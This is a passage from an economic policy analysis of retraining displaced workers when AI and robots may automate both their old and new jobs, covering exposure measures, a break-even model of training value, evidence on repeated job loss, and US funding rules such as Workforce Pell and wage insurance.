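The example also shows why jobs with higher language-model exposure tend to have lower robotics exposure. Language models are best at speaking, reading and writing, which have little to do with grasping or moving around. Because the score is a weighted average, a job that gives more weight to language must give less to physical abilities. Across 22 job families, Sartor and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.93 between the two measures, meaning that one ranking is almost the reverse of the other. Construction and extraction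 has the highest robotics exposure and the lowest language-model exposure.

Part of that reversal comes from how the scores are calculated, so it doesn't mean that jobs exposed to robots are protected from software. A truck driver's paperwork is exposed to language models even if it has little effect on her score. Nurses are near the middle on both measures because their work combines physical care with talking, reading and making decisions.

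Robotics exposure is higher in jobs that pay less, require less education or employ few women. WIOA mainly serves people without degrees, so robots are more likely to be the main automation risk for the workers it trains than for workers with degrees.

Sartor and colleagues call their measure an upper bound. It assumes that robots will eventually have every capability on the list, and it ignores cost, safety rules and whether anyone is building such robots. The exact scores depend on the language model's judgement, but the ranking of occupations seems fairly stable, since scores from a second model had a 0.98 correlation with the originals.

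Some jobs rate differently on a measure of what robots can already do. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, rates whether existing robots can perform each physical task in O\*NET. They can do about three-quarters of physical tasks, which take up 34% of all working hours, but mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, while nursing and general repair work are not.

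The two measures differ for repair work. Sartor and colleagues give installation and repair jobs a long-run exposure score of 0.92, nearly as high as transport, because the work needs dexterity and movement that robots might one day have. Today's robots can do little of it, even in tightly controlled surroundings. Truck driving and repair work therefore have almost the same long-run exposure but differ greatly in how much of the work robots can do now.

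### Robots are still expensive

Robots that can do a job usually cost more than the people who do it. Anthropic estimates that robots are cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices kept falling at their past rate.

A Korean news report on the study, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), puts that rate at about 3% a year. It gives welding as an example of why costs stay high. A robot with a camera can weld, but automating the rest of the welder's job, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as employing a person. Automating packing is closer to being worthwhile, since robots can do 97% of the work.

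The 40-year figure depends heavily on how fast prices fall. If they fell by 3% a year, a robot would cost about 30% of today's price after 40 years (0.97^40 = 0.30). At 10% a year, it would reach that price in about 12 years. Mass production of general-purpose robots could speed up the fall, while the need to adapt each machine to its workplace could slow it down.

Robots' abilities have also improved slowly. Anthropic estimates that each year they become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, the share of physical work robots can't do would fall only from about 26% to 21% over ten years (0.26 × 0.98^10 = 0.21). But Anthropic's study also found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs more exposed to robots, so slow progress can still hurt workers over a career.

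### Driverless trucks and general-purpose robots

Driving may be automated sooner than the average physical job. Self-driving cars already carry passengers on public roads, which are much less predictable than a factory floor. An Anthropic representative told the Korean outlet that physical automation would probably come first in areas such as transport and logistics, where robots are already in use.

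Driverless freight has had a less steady start. Aurora, a US developer of self-driving trucks, began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. That episode is too old to show how common driverless trucks are at the end of 2026, but it shows that a company may keep a person in the cab even after the software can drive. Truck drivers also inspect vehicles and secure loads, and, as with the welder, those tasks could be expensive to automate.

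In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in transportation and warehousing will grow by 3.1%, or 207,300 jobs, between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3.5% for the whole economy. The sector includes couriers, pilots and warehouse workers, so the number of truck drivers could fall even if the total grows.

General-purpose robots would threaten a much wider range of physical jobs, but forecasts of their arrival have repeatedly been too early. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Wall Street analyst who thought in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005, South Korea's information minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020.

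Recent progress in robotics is still striking, partly because general AI models have turned out to be good at controlling robots. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) tested Claude on a set of tasks with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, the best Claude model could not do the tasks on its own and got stuck connecting to the robot. By June 2026, a newer model working alone was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at every task the teams had completed. *Project Fetch* adds that language models are far from having solved robotics.

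Safety is one remaining obstacle. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five recent Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when answering questions about the situations in writing, but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. One small model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the tests to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a real home. Still, a hospital would want much better results before letting such a robot near patients, and this gives trainees who went into nursing some protection from automation.

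### Jobs that people call safe from AI

Carpentry, plumbing and electrical work are good choices for avoiding today's chatbots, but construction has the highest long-run robotics exposure of any job family. The safety of these trades therefore depends on robots remaining clumsy or expensive, though people often call a job safe from AI when a language model cannot do it. More young people are turning to these trades, according to a report cited by CBS News from Jobber, a company that sells software to service businesses. In the report, 77% of Generation Z said it was important for their future job to be hard to automate.

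Official career information has the same gap. In August 2026 the government began sorting occupations into four levels of AI exposure by combining five existing measures, including Felten's, beta and Anthropic's observed exposure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). None of these covers robotics, and those that estimate what AI could do assume the abilities it had in mid-2023 or earlier. The Bureau warns that a "low" rating does not necessarily mean an occupation is safe from future technology, but a jobseeker who sees only the rating could easily miss that warning.

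Nursing jobs seem more secure than truck driving jobs, and nursing's middling exposure scores are only part of the reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that private healthcare and social assistance will add about 2.2 million jobs by 2035, largely because the population is ageing. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) lists registered nurses among the occupations that the government expects to add the most jobs. Growing demand could keep nurses in work even if machines take over some of their tasks.

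Customer service, which 3.2% of trainees entered, looks like a worse destination. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026) reports that customer service led job losses among 18 AI-exposed occupations between May 2024 and May 2025. Employment in the 18 occupations together fell by only 0.2%, while total employment rose by 0.8%. These figures don't show that AI caused the losses.

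Anthropic estimates that about 80% of work, measured by time, is exposed to either robots or language models. The rest is mostly highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots don't yet have. Retraining therefore can't move everyone into unexposed work, and most trainees' prospects depend on how soon a machine can do their new job well and cheaply enough to replace them. If the former cashier had trained as a truck driver at 41, she would have needed the job to last about 25 years to reach retirement. If robot prices followed past trends, robots would still be too expensive for more than 90% of job tasks by then, but driving could well be among the exceptions.

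## How much does the risk of a second job loss reduce the value of training?

A simple model shows how much extra pay makes training worthwhile when the new job might disappear. It uses five numbers:

- **C:** the cost of training, including wages lost while studying.
- **G:** the extra pay per year, compared with what the worker would have earned without training.
- **h:** the chance each year that the new job disappears.
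- **N:** the number of years until retirement.
- **r:** the discount rate, which makes later money count for less.

value of training = G × (sum over t from 1 to N of ((1 − h)/(1 + r))^t) − C

If the job has a chance h of disappearing each year, the chance that it still exists after t years is (1 − h)^t. For now, we assume that the extra pay stops for good when the job goes, and that the worker is then no worse off than if she had never trained. When h = 0, the formula is the one Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) used in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* to explain who enrols in training.

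A five-month course might cost a displaced worker $15,000, most of it in lost pay. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that displaced workers aged 35 or over in Washington State earned about 75% less while studying roughly full time. They call this an upper limit because some of those people may have enrolled only after failing to find work. At that rate, someone who used to earn $40,000 a year would lose $12,500 in pay over five months, and the course itself might cost another $2,500.

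Suppose the course raises pay by $5,000 a year, a little less than the matched estimate for WIOA trainees from exposed occupations. The worker has 15 years left to work, and the discount rate is 3%. The table compares this course with a hypothetical two-year course that costs $60,000 and raises pay by $10,000 a year.

| Yearly chance of losing the new job | Value of extra pay, short course | Short course after costs | Long course after costs |
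|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $51,500 | $36,500 | $43,100 |
| 4% | $44,700 | $29,700 | $29,400 |
| 10% | $30,000 | $15,000 | $100 |
| 20% | $17,000 | $2,000 | −$26,000 |
| 30% | $10,600 | −$4,400 | −$38,900 |

The short course breaks even at a yearly risk of job loss of about 22.5%, and the long one at about 10%. The long course is the better choice if the risk is below about 4%, and the short one is better above that. At a yearly risk of 20%, a job has only an even chance of lasting three years (0.8³ = 0.51). Short, cheap training for such a job can still pay off, but long training may lose a lot of money.

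A 20% yearly risk of job loss would be far above past rates. About 7.4 million Americans lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 under the Displaced Worker Survey's definition, or roughly 1.5% of the labour force of about 170 million each year. The survey misses some losses, and new employees are probably at more risk than average, but there is no sign in the employment data so far that AI-exposed occupations are losing a fifth of their jobs each year.

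The size of the pay gain matters as much as the risk. If the short course raised pay by only $2,000 a year, which is closer to what randomised trials suggest, it would break even at a risk of about 6.6% instead of 22.5%.

The return on real training can also be small enough for a modest risk of job loss to erase it. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that a year of community college returned $2.27 for every dollar that displaced men aged 35 or over put in. The return to society was $1.34 per dollar once the subsidies and the economic cost of the taxes that fund them were included. Both figures assume that the men work for another 22 years and keep the whole gain. A yearly job-loss risk of roughly 10% would wipe out the men's own profit, and a risk of about 3% would wipe out society's.

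### Adding the cost of the second loss

Losing a job usually does more harm than ending the extra pay from a course. The worker may spend months unemployed and then have to accept lower pay than she would have earned without training. Call this additional cost L. Its expected value is

L × (sum over t from 1 to N of h × (1 − h)^(t − 1)/(1 + r)^t)

A displaced worker could also lose the job she would have taken without training, so the value of training is reduced only by the difference between the expected cost of a second job loss with training and without it. If both jobs are equally risky, the cost of a second loss doesn't affect whether she should train.

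If the other job has a 5% yearly risk of loss and the new one 20%, training adds an expected cost of 0.41 × L. The table shows how this changes the value of the short course for someone earning $40,000 a year, counting only the first loss of either job.

| Cost of losing the job (L) | Value of short course at 20% risk | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000 | 22.5% |
| Three months' pay ($10,000) | −$2,100 | 18% |
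| 1.4 years' pay ($56,000) | −$21,000 | 10.6% |

Both costs in the table come from studies of displaced workers. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) found that the most common loss over five years was three months' pay. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) put the average loss at 1.4 years' pay for American men who lost jobs in mass layoffs while unemployment was below 6%. According to Picker's 2012 summary of that research, *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss*, the men had been in their jobs for at least three years, and the estimate adds up their losses over 20 years. Women's losses were smaller.

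The lower cost estimate is probably more accurate for someone who loses a new job quickly. In Jacobson and colleagues' Washington data, workers who had spent one and a half to three years with their employer were earning about 10% less four years after losing the job. Those with six or more years' service were earning about 30% less. A retrained worker who stays longer in the new job collects more of the extra pay but also stands to lose more if that job ends.

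If AI displaced many office workers at once, each of them could lose more pay. Davis and von Wachter found that men who lost their jobs while unemployment was above 8% lost an average of 2.8 years' pay, twice as much as when unemployment was low.

### How often one job loss leads to another

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), the classic study of lasting losses, used Pennsylvania records to compare workers who left shrinking firms with similar workers who kept their jobs. It found long-term earnings losses averaging 25% a year. The 1992 working-paper version reports little recovery after the third year. The displaced workers had at least six years' service, and many lost their jobs in the deep recession of the early 1980s, so their losses were probably larger than most.

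*Persistent Effects of Job Displacement* (Stevens, 1997) uses a survey that follows the same Americans for many years to examine how much of the lasting damage comes from losing further jobs. Six or more years after displacement, workers' earnings were still about 9% below their expected level. Among those who avoided another displacement, earnings were only 1% below that level, although wages were still 4% lower. If 40% of the workers had lost another job, those workers' earnings would have to be about 21% below their expected level to produce the 9% average (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%).

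People who keep losing jobs might simply be less employable. Stevens's method controls for differences between workers that stay constant over time, but not for changes such as a new illness. The working-paper version, *Long-Term Effects of Job Displacement*, found that repeated losses were not heavily concentrated in any identifiable group, so a few unusual workers are less likely to explain the result.

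In *Searching for Job Security and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Jarosch (2023) explains the lasting damage from job loss with a model in which some jobs are more secure than others and workers gradually move up to safer ones. Someone who loses a secure job has to start again on what Jarosch calls "slippery bottom rungs", where another spell of unemployment is more likely. After fitting the model to German social security records, Jarosch concluded that the loss of job security, together with its effect on workers' skills, was the main reason for the damage. A retrained worker may therefore be more likely than her colleagues to lose her job, even if AI never affects her new occupation.

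Workers who lose jobs to technology seem to do worse than other displaced workers. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by the Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, who followed more than 20,000 Americans. They identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980. Over the ten years after losing a job in one of these occupations, workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Workers displaced by technology also tended to move into more routine work.

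In the same research, people who took a vocational or technical programme within three years of losing their job were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Their pay grew by only about two percentage points more over the decade, or around $800 a year by the end for someone who started on $40,000. In the model's terms, training did more to lower h than to raise G. If L is $10,000 and the short course moves a worker from a job with a 5% yearly risk of loss to one with a 2% risk, the lower risk of a second loss would add about $2,300 to the course's value. However, workers who sign up for training may be better at keeping jobs anyway, and these results concern earlier technologies.

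### Averages hide very different outcomes

More recent studies suggest that most displaced workers don't suffer large losses. Hanushek and colleagues studied everyone who lost a job when a firm closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. A minority had catastrophic losses, which raised the average loss, while about a quarter of the workers were better off after five years. In the United States, *Heterogeneous Effects of Job Displacement on Earnings* (2020) found that people displaced in 1997–98 earned 13% less on average, but that 45% of them earned more than they would have if they had kept their jobs. The 45% estimate assumes that workers would otherwise have kept the same rank in the earnings distribution, and the American economy was strong at the time.

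It is hard to predict who will have the large losses. In the underlying German paper, *Adjusters and Casualties*, Hanushek and colleagues found widely different outcomes even among people of the same age, sex and education who had worked for the same firm. A caseworker who used the average loss for L would overstate the cost for most clients and badly understate it for a few.

The German workers who recovered quickly had changed occupation, industry or region straight after the closure. Those with the worst losses eventually made about as many changes, but later. In the older Pennsylvania results, by contrast, manufacturing workers who left the sector lost 38% of their earnings, while those who stayed lost about 20%. Both findings could be right if workers tend to do better when they choose to move early than when they are forced to move late. A two-year course delays the start of a new job,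 which might add to their losses. But few of the German workers went back to education, so the study can't show whether time spent training does as much harm as time spent unemployed.

### What losing one job to AI says about the next

None of these studies compares the old job's risk of automation with the new job's. If the two jobs share tasks, the automation of one is evidence that the other could be automated too.

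Suppose there is a 50% chance of a broad wave of office automation over the next five years. Each office occupation has a 60% chance of being automated if the wave comes and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The table shows what would happen to a clerk's old occupation, and to another office occupation she is considering, in 1,000 possible futures.

| | Wave comes | No wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
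| Old occupation automated | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Old and new occupations both automated | 180 | 5 | 185 |

At the start, each occupation has a 35% chance of being automated (350 of the 1,000 futures). AI also automates the new occupation in 185 of the 350 futures in which it automates the clerk's old one, so losing the old occupation raises the risk for the new one to about 53%. The risk rises because the clerk now has good reason to think that the wave has come, not because the work itself has changed. If her old occupation had survived the five years, the risk for the other one would have been only about 25%.

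A 35% risk of a second job loss over five years is about 8.3% a year, and a 53% risk is about 14%. If those yearly risks continued for 15 years, the long course would be worth $7,100 after costs at the lower risk but would lose $12,700 at the higher one. The short course would be worth $18,600 at the lower risk and $8,700 at the higher one. These figures leave out the cost of a second job loss.

The strength of the warning depends on why the worker lost her job. If the supermarket closed because its rent went up, the former cashier has learned nothing about office automation, and her estimate should stay at 35%. Many workers don't know the cause. Suppose the clerk had a 20% chance of losing her job for an unrelated reason, whether or not the wave came, and she knows only that she lost it. Her estimate for the new occupation should then be about 45%, between the other two estimates.

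### What the model leaves out

AI could raise the pay of people who use it. At a 10% risk, the extra pay from the short course would be worth about $38,400 instead of $30,000 if it grew by 5% a year. AI could also lower pay for a skill without eliminating the job. In the model, extra pay that shrinks by 20% a year is worth the same as extra pay with a 20% yearly chance of disappearing, though the worker avoids the other costs of losing a job.

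*Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) examines falling pay in a model of an education planner who divides teaching time between two skills. AI makes one skill easier to teach but also lowers what employers pay for it. A planner who ignores the effect on pay spends too much time on that skill, and the mistake grows as AI improves. This result assumes that the harm to pay outweighs the benefit to teaching, so it shows how the mistake could happen but not how large it is in practice.

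Skills can also keep raising a worker's pay after the new job disappears. If half of the extra pay continued, the short course would be worth more than it cost at any level of risk, not counting the cost of a second job loss. At a 20% risk, the long course would break even if about 30% of its extra pay continued. Long training for a risky job is therefore much easier to justify if it teaches skills that other employers will pay for. But if AI automates many related jobs together, fewer of those employers will need those skills.

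Training is usually worth much more to younger workers, because they have more years to benefit from it. Jacobson and colleagues give an example in which training costs $10,000 and raises pay by $2,000 a year, with a discount rate of 2%. After subtracting its cost, the training is worth $15,700 to a 50-year-old with 15 years left to work and $40,000 to a 30-year-old with 35 years left. Adding a 10% yearly risk of job loss reduces these values to about $2,700 and $4,800, so the younger worker's advantage shrinks from $24,300 to about $2,100. At 41, the former cashier might have 25 years left to work instead of the 15 in the main example. The ten extra years would add about $18,000 to the value of the short course if her new job had a 2% yearly risk of loss, but less than $400 if the risk were 20%.

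## How should retraining policy allow for automation of both old and new jobs?

Public training money in the United States mostly follows employers' demand for workers. A WIOA voucher can only be used for a state-approved course that leads to job openings the worker can reach. The newest federal grants define demand in much the same way, and their rules do not include a test of AI exposure.

### How funders choose occupations now

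Those grants, known as Workforce Pell, began in July 2026 and extend Pell Grants to courses that last at least 8 but less than 15 weeks. (The former cashier's five-month course would be too long.) Under the Department of Education's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026), a governor must approve each course before the federal government does. The course must lead to an occupation that is high-skill, high-wage or in demand. An occupation counts as in demand if it has, or is likely to have, enough jobs to matter to the local economy. States must review their choices at least every two years.

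States have interpreted these rules very differently, as CC Daily's *Pennsylvania approved 19 occupations for Workforce Pell. North Carolina approved 364* (2026) shows. The table compares two of the strictest states, using the Pennsylvania Department of Education's *Initial Occupation Selection Methodology* and the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Workforce Pell Grant Program (WPG) Guidelines*.

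| | Pennsylvania | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations on the list | 19 | 25 |
| Pay test | Entry-level pay of at least $23,475 | Median pay above $47,499 |
| Demand test | Projected demand of at least 100 workers a year | On the state's 2025 list of growth occupations |
| AI exposure test | None | None |
| Examples | Computer support, truck drivers, home health aides | Computer support, paralegals, drafters |

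The two pay tests aren't directly comparable, but they show why a state that required both high pay and low AI exposure might have a very short list of occupations. Texas's threshold excludes low-paid care work but admits paralegals and drafters, who do most of their work at a computer. Pennsylvania's admits home health aides, whose work is hard for a chatbot to do but pays badly. Texas also starts from employment projections for 2022–2032, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of the base year.

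Colleges must also meet targets for results. At least 70% of students must finish, and at least 70% must have a job in the second quarter after they leave. Any job counts until mid-2029. After that, the job must be in the occupation the course prepares people for or a comparable one.

From 2030–31, a course's fees also can't exceed its "value-added earnings", which are the median earnings of working graduates, adjusted for local prices, minus 150% of the poverty line. On Pennsylvania's figures, median earnings of $30,000 would give value-added earnings of $6,525 ($30,000 − $23,475). The name is misleading, because the figure would be the same if the graduates had already earned $30,000 before the course.

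This earnings test would also be slow to reflect automation. The first test will use 2028 earnings for students who finished in 2026–27. If employers stopped hiring for an occupation in 2029, the earnings test would first show it in July 2031. The job-placement test should show it sooner, but both would miss later job losses, as WIOA's measures do.

### Screening courses for AI exposure

A state could score each course's target occupation on several exposure measures and refuse to fund courses for the most exposed ones. Using only one measure would be risky, as truck driving shows, but combining scores is not straightforward. The table applies three simple rules to the scores that Sartor and colleagues gave to broad job families, where zero is the average occupation.

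| Course | Language-model exposure | Robotics exposure | Average | Refuse if either is above zero | Refuse if both are above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office administration | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.00 | Refuse | Fund |
| Truck driving | −0.73 | 1.01 | 0.14 | Refuse | Fund |
| Practical nursing | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Medical assisting | −0.36 | 0.00 | −0.18 | Fund | Fund |

The "both" rule allows funding for office work and truck driving but not nursing, which seems backwards. Averaging has a similar flaw, because a low score for robots cancels out a high score for software, even though either one alone could displace a worker. The "either" rule makes more sense in principle, but Anthropic estimates that about 80% of work is exposed to robots or language models, so a strict version would leave little to fund.

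Suppose the truck-driving course, which leads to an occupation on Pennsylvania's list, lasts ten weeks and costs a trainee $5,000 in fees and $6,000 in lost pay. She recovers the $11,000 in a little over two years if the course raises her pay by $5,000 a year, but in five and a half years if it raises her pay by only $2,000 a year.

The official deciding whether to fund truck-driver training therefore needs to judge whether companies will still hire new drivers over the next two to six years, not whether robots will eventually drive trucks. It seems fairly safe to expect that companies will still be hiring in two years, given that even one with working driverless trucks put a person back in the cab. Whether they will be hiring in six years is much harder to predict.

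I think a sensible official would fund this course if local drivers earn $5,000 more than the applicant otherwise would, and would tell her about the robotics score. If the gain is $2,000, the official should first look for a course with a quicker payoff. A two-year course costing $60,000 would need much stronger evidence that the job will last. A single cut-off for all courses doesn't account for this difference in cost.

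Linking courses to occupations is also imprecise. Texas's list, for example, connects computer support with degrees in agricultural economics. Since many trainees find work in other fields, a screen could easily exclude a course because of a job that few of its students would take.

### The courses a screen might remove

The best evidence against a strict screen comes from the sector programmes described earlier. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage workers and found that they raised earnings by 12% to 34% after training, partly by getting people into better-paid industries and occupations. Two of the best-known providers, Per Scholas and Year Up, train people for computer support, and Year Up also trains them for office jobs in finance. A screen based on language-model exposure would probably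 reject many of these courses.

The gains are large enough to justify a lot of risk. Suppose a course in computer support raises pay by $5,000 a year, and a course for a less exposed job raises it by $1,000. For a worker with 15 years left to work, the model of training's value puts the less exposed job's extra pay at about $10,300 if that job has a 2% yearly risk of disappearing. The computer-support job's extra pay is worth more unless its risk is above about 30% a year. Including the cost of a second job loss would lower that threshold, but the cost would have to be large to reverse the ranking at ordinary levels of risk.

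The trials enrolled people before ChatGPT was released, however, so they can't show that employers still want as many beginners in computer support. The programmes also screened applicants, so the results may not apply to every displaced worker. Jacobs calls the evidence on sector programmes overwhelmingly positive but notes that the programmes may change who gets the good jobs without creating more of them.

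A state could keep funding these courses and check every few months how many recent graduates find jobs in the field. AI seems to reduce hiring before it causes many layoffs, so a sharp fall in placements would be an early warning. The warning would come too late for students who had just finished, but a ban on funding the courses based on today's exposure scores might deny good jobs to many more people.

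### Short courses and widely used skills

Choosing the wrong field costs less if the course is short. Suppose a $40,000 programme has four equal stages, and there is a 30% chance that hiring in the field collapses after the first. A student who can stop after that stage saves $30,000 if hiring collapses, or $9,000 on average. The Workforce Pell rules encourage training in stages by requiring courses to count towards a longer certificate or degree. Most courses must also lead to a "stackable" credential, which people can build on with further credentials.

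Few existing courses qualify for Workforce Pell. Workshift's *Workforce Pell's Slow Rollout Begins* reports that only about 330 of more than 50,000 short programmes at North Carolina's community colleges meet the requirements. The programmes' short length is also a problem. The OECD found that workers in many high-risk occupations could not reach a safe alternative within six months of training, and the large gains for injured Danish workers came from degrees.

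When workers stack credentials, their credits usually count towards a higher qualification in the same field, so a certificate in medical billing is more likely to lead to a degree in health records than to one in nursing. If AI automates most office work in healthcare, both the certificate and the degree lose value. Credits would protect workers better if colleges accepted them towards qualifications in other fields, and governors could favour courses covered by agreements to do so.

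Teaching skills that many occupations use is another way to prepare workers for an unknown job, although some of these skills, such as writing and summarising, are now widely exposed to AI. Some of the most useful ones are also hard to teach in a classroom. People learn to handle angry customers, for example, mainly through practice at work. Heck estimates that Americans spend about 80,000 hours at work, compared with about 13,000 hours in school before college.

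General skills are also hard to prove to an employer. Katz and colleagues found that skills seemed to matter most when they were transferable and certifiable, so general training probably works best alongside a recognised qualification. Some employers are relaxing their requirements, and Heck says more than 30 states have moved towards hiring public employees for their skills instead of their degrees.

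### Apprenticeships and employers

An apprentice earns a wage while learning, which avoids much of the lost pay that makes other training expensive. An employer's willingness to pay that wage is also better evidence of demand than a ten-year forecast. Under the Workforce Pell rules, the classroom part of a registered apprenticeship automatically meets the tests for demand and employers' needs. Apprentices did better than the workers they were matched with in Jacobs and Canedy's study, though employers may pick apprentices who would have done well anyway.

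An employer who needs an apprentice today may not have a job for them in five years. Apprentices also start with simple tasks, which AI may automate first. If so, employers could stop taking apprentices while keeping their experienced staff. That would be bad for jobseekers, but at least they and the government wouldn't have spent money on courses for jobs that no longer take beginners.

Employers can also retrain the staff they already have. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* argues that businesses have some responsibility to do this. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) urges employers to retrain and redeploy people before cutting jobs, though Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in other companies handling the consequences well. Retraining by employers doesn't help people who have already lost their jobs, like the former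 cashier.

### Paying for a second course

The government could promise to pay for another course if the first one stops being useful, instead of trying to pick an occupation that will last. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that gave training and income support to workers who lost jobs because of trade, gives some reason to think people would need a second course. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose applications went to strict ones. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

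Jacobs cites a matched study that found much worse results, with TAA participants less likely to work in the first couple of years and still earning slightly less after four. Hyman's comparison is probably more reliable than matching because chance largely determined who got which investigator. Either way, one round of training didn't raise pay for the rest of a career.

A right to a second course would be difficult to budget for if AI automated many jobs at once. Suppose 100,000 people train for office work and a second course costs $13,000, the average cost of a place in the randomised trials. In the earlier example of office automation, 60% of occupations were automated if there was a broad wave and 10% if there wasn't. If everyone affected claimed, the bill would be $780 million with a wave and $130 million without one. Covering more office workers wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, as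 covering more people normally does for an insurer, because their claims would all come at the same time. The federal government could borrow to cover a bad year more easily than a state could.

A second course also means more months without full pay for the worker, and someone who first retrained at 41 might be 50 by the time she needs it. Promising a second course could still make sense, because the promise costs little if the first job lasts, but it would not justify funding weak courses the first time.

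### Wage insurance

Wage insurance helps people who move to safer but lower-paid work. TAA offered it to workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. It covered half the gap between old and new pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. A clerk who left a $45,000 job for a care job paying $33,000 would qualify for $6,000 a year, but the cap would limit her to $10,000 over two years instead of $12,000.

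Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested the insurance by comparing workers just old enough to qualify with those just too young. The eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more in total over the following years. Most of the extra earnings came from spending less time out of work. The researchers concluded that the insurance paid for itself.

These results suggest that getting back to work quickly was worth more than holding out for better pay, which eases the worry that wage insurance pushes people into the first bad job they find. That is less clear for a 30-year-old with time to train as a nurse. The payments also stop after two years, while a cut in pay can last much longer.

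A bigger problem is deciding who qualifies. *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), published by the think tank Third Way in May, includes federal wage insurance for people who take lower-paid work because AI displaced them, The Hill reports. But it is often unclear whether AI caused a job loss. TAA had a similar requirement for trade, and *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Equitable Growth, 2026) concludes that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was supposed to help. TAA stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Covering every displaced worker would cost more but would avoid disputes over what caused each job loss.

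### Income support instead of prediction

Unemployment insurance doesn't require predicting which jobs AI will automate. It pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own, whether the cause was AI or an increase in their employer's rent. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes this case, noting that the system already operates in all 50 states and can respond automatically to different shocks. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also recommends strengthening support for people who lose a job for any reason.

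Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that unemployment insurance was never meant for large, prolonged disruption or for retraining. Benefits replace only part of a worker's pay and in most states last no more than 26 weeks. That is long enough that they could support someone through a ten-week driving course, but not a nursing degree. If the jobs a worker knows how to do are permanently gone, six months of benefits may only postpone the problem.

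These positions are compatible if the government raises benefits and also improves training, as Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* recommends. It warns against betting heavily on one kind of retraining. Spreading money across several kinds reduces the risk only if they don't fail together. If two occupations each have a 35% chance of automation and the chances are unrelated, there is about a 12% chance that both will be automated (0.35²). For the two related office occupations in the earlier example, that chance was 18.5%. Ten different office courses may therefore offer much less protection than two courses in unrelated fields.

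*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions administer unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to help the unions recruit members. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan) proposes a new form of insurance against disruption from AI.

### When everyone trains for the same safe jobs

If exposure scores steer many displaced workers into a few occupations, pay there may fall, as in the earlier example of clerks moving into warehouses. How far it falls depends on how many more people employers hire when pay drops. Suppose training adds 10% to a region's supply of nursing assistants. If employers hire 2% more of them for each 1% pay cut, pay needs to fall by about 5% for everyone to find work. If they hire only 0.5% more, pay needs to fall by about 20%. Where public insurance programmes largely fix what care providers can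 charge, pay may change less and more trainees may fail to find a job.

This is probably not a serious problem at the present scale. About 182,000 people a year train under WIOA, and if 16% became truck drivers, around 29,000 people would join an occupation of roughly 2.2 million. Even if none of them would have become drivers otherwise, the occupation would grow by only 1.3%. With ten times as many trainees, it would grow by 13% in a single year, and pay might fall by a fifth or more in the worse of the two cases above.

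Direct evidence also shows that helping some jobseekers can hurt others. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomised how many young, educated jobseekers in each French area got intensive help finding work. Those who got help were at first more likely to find a stable job, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where jobs were scarce. The help was job placement rather than training in new skills, so retraining for occupations with shortages should do less harm.

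A state can limit crowding by comparing the number of people already training for an occupation with the number of job openings in it. Pennsylvania's threshold of 100 workers a year would do little to prevent crowding, because a few large colleges could together train that many people.

### Where the 2026 plans differ

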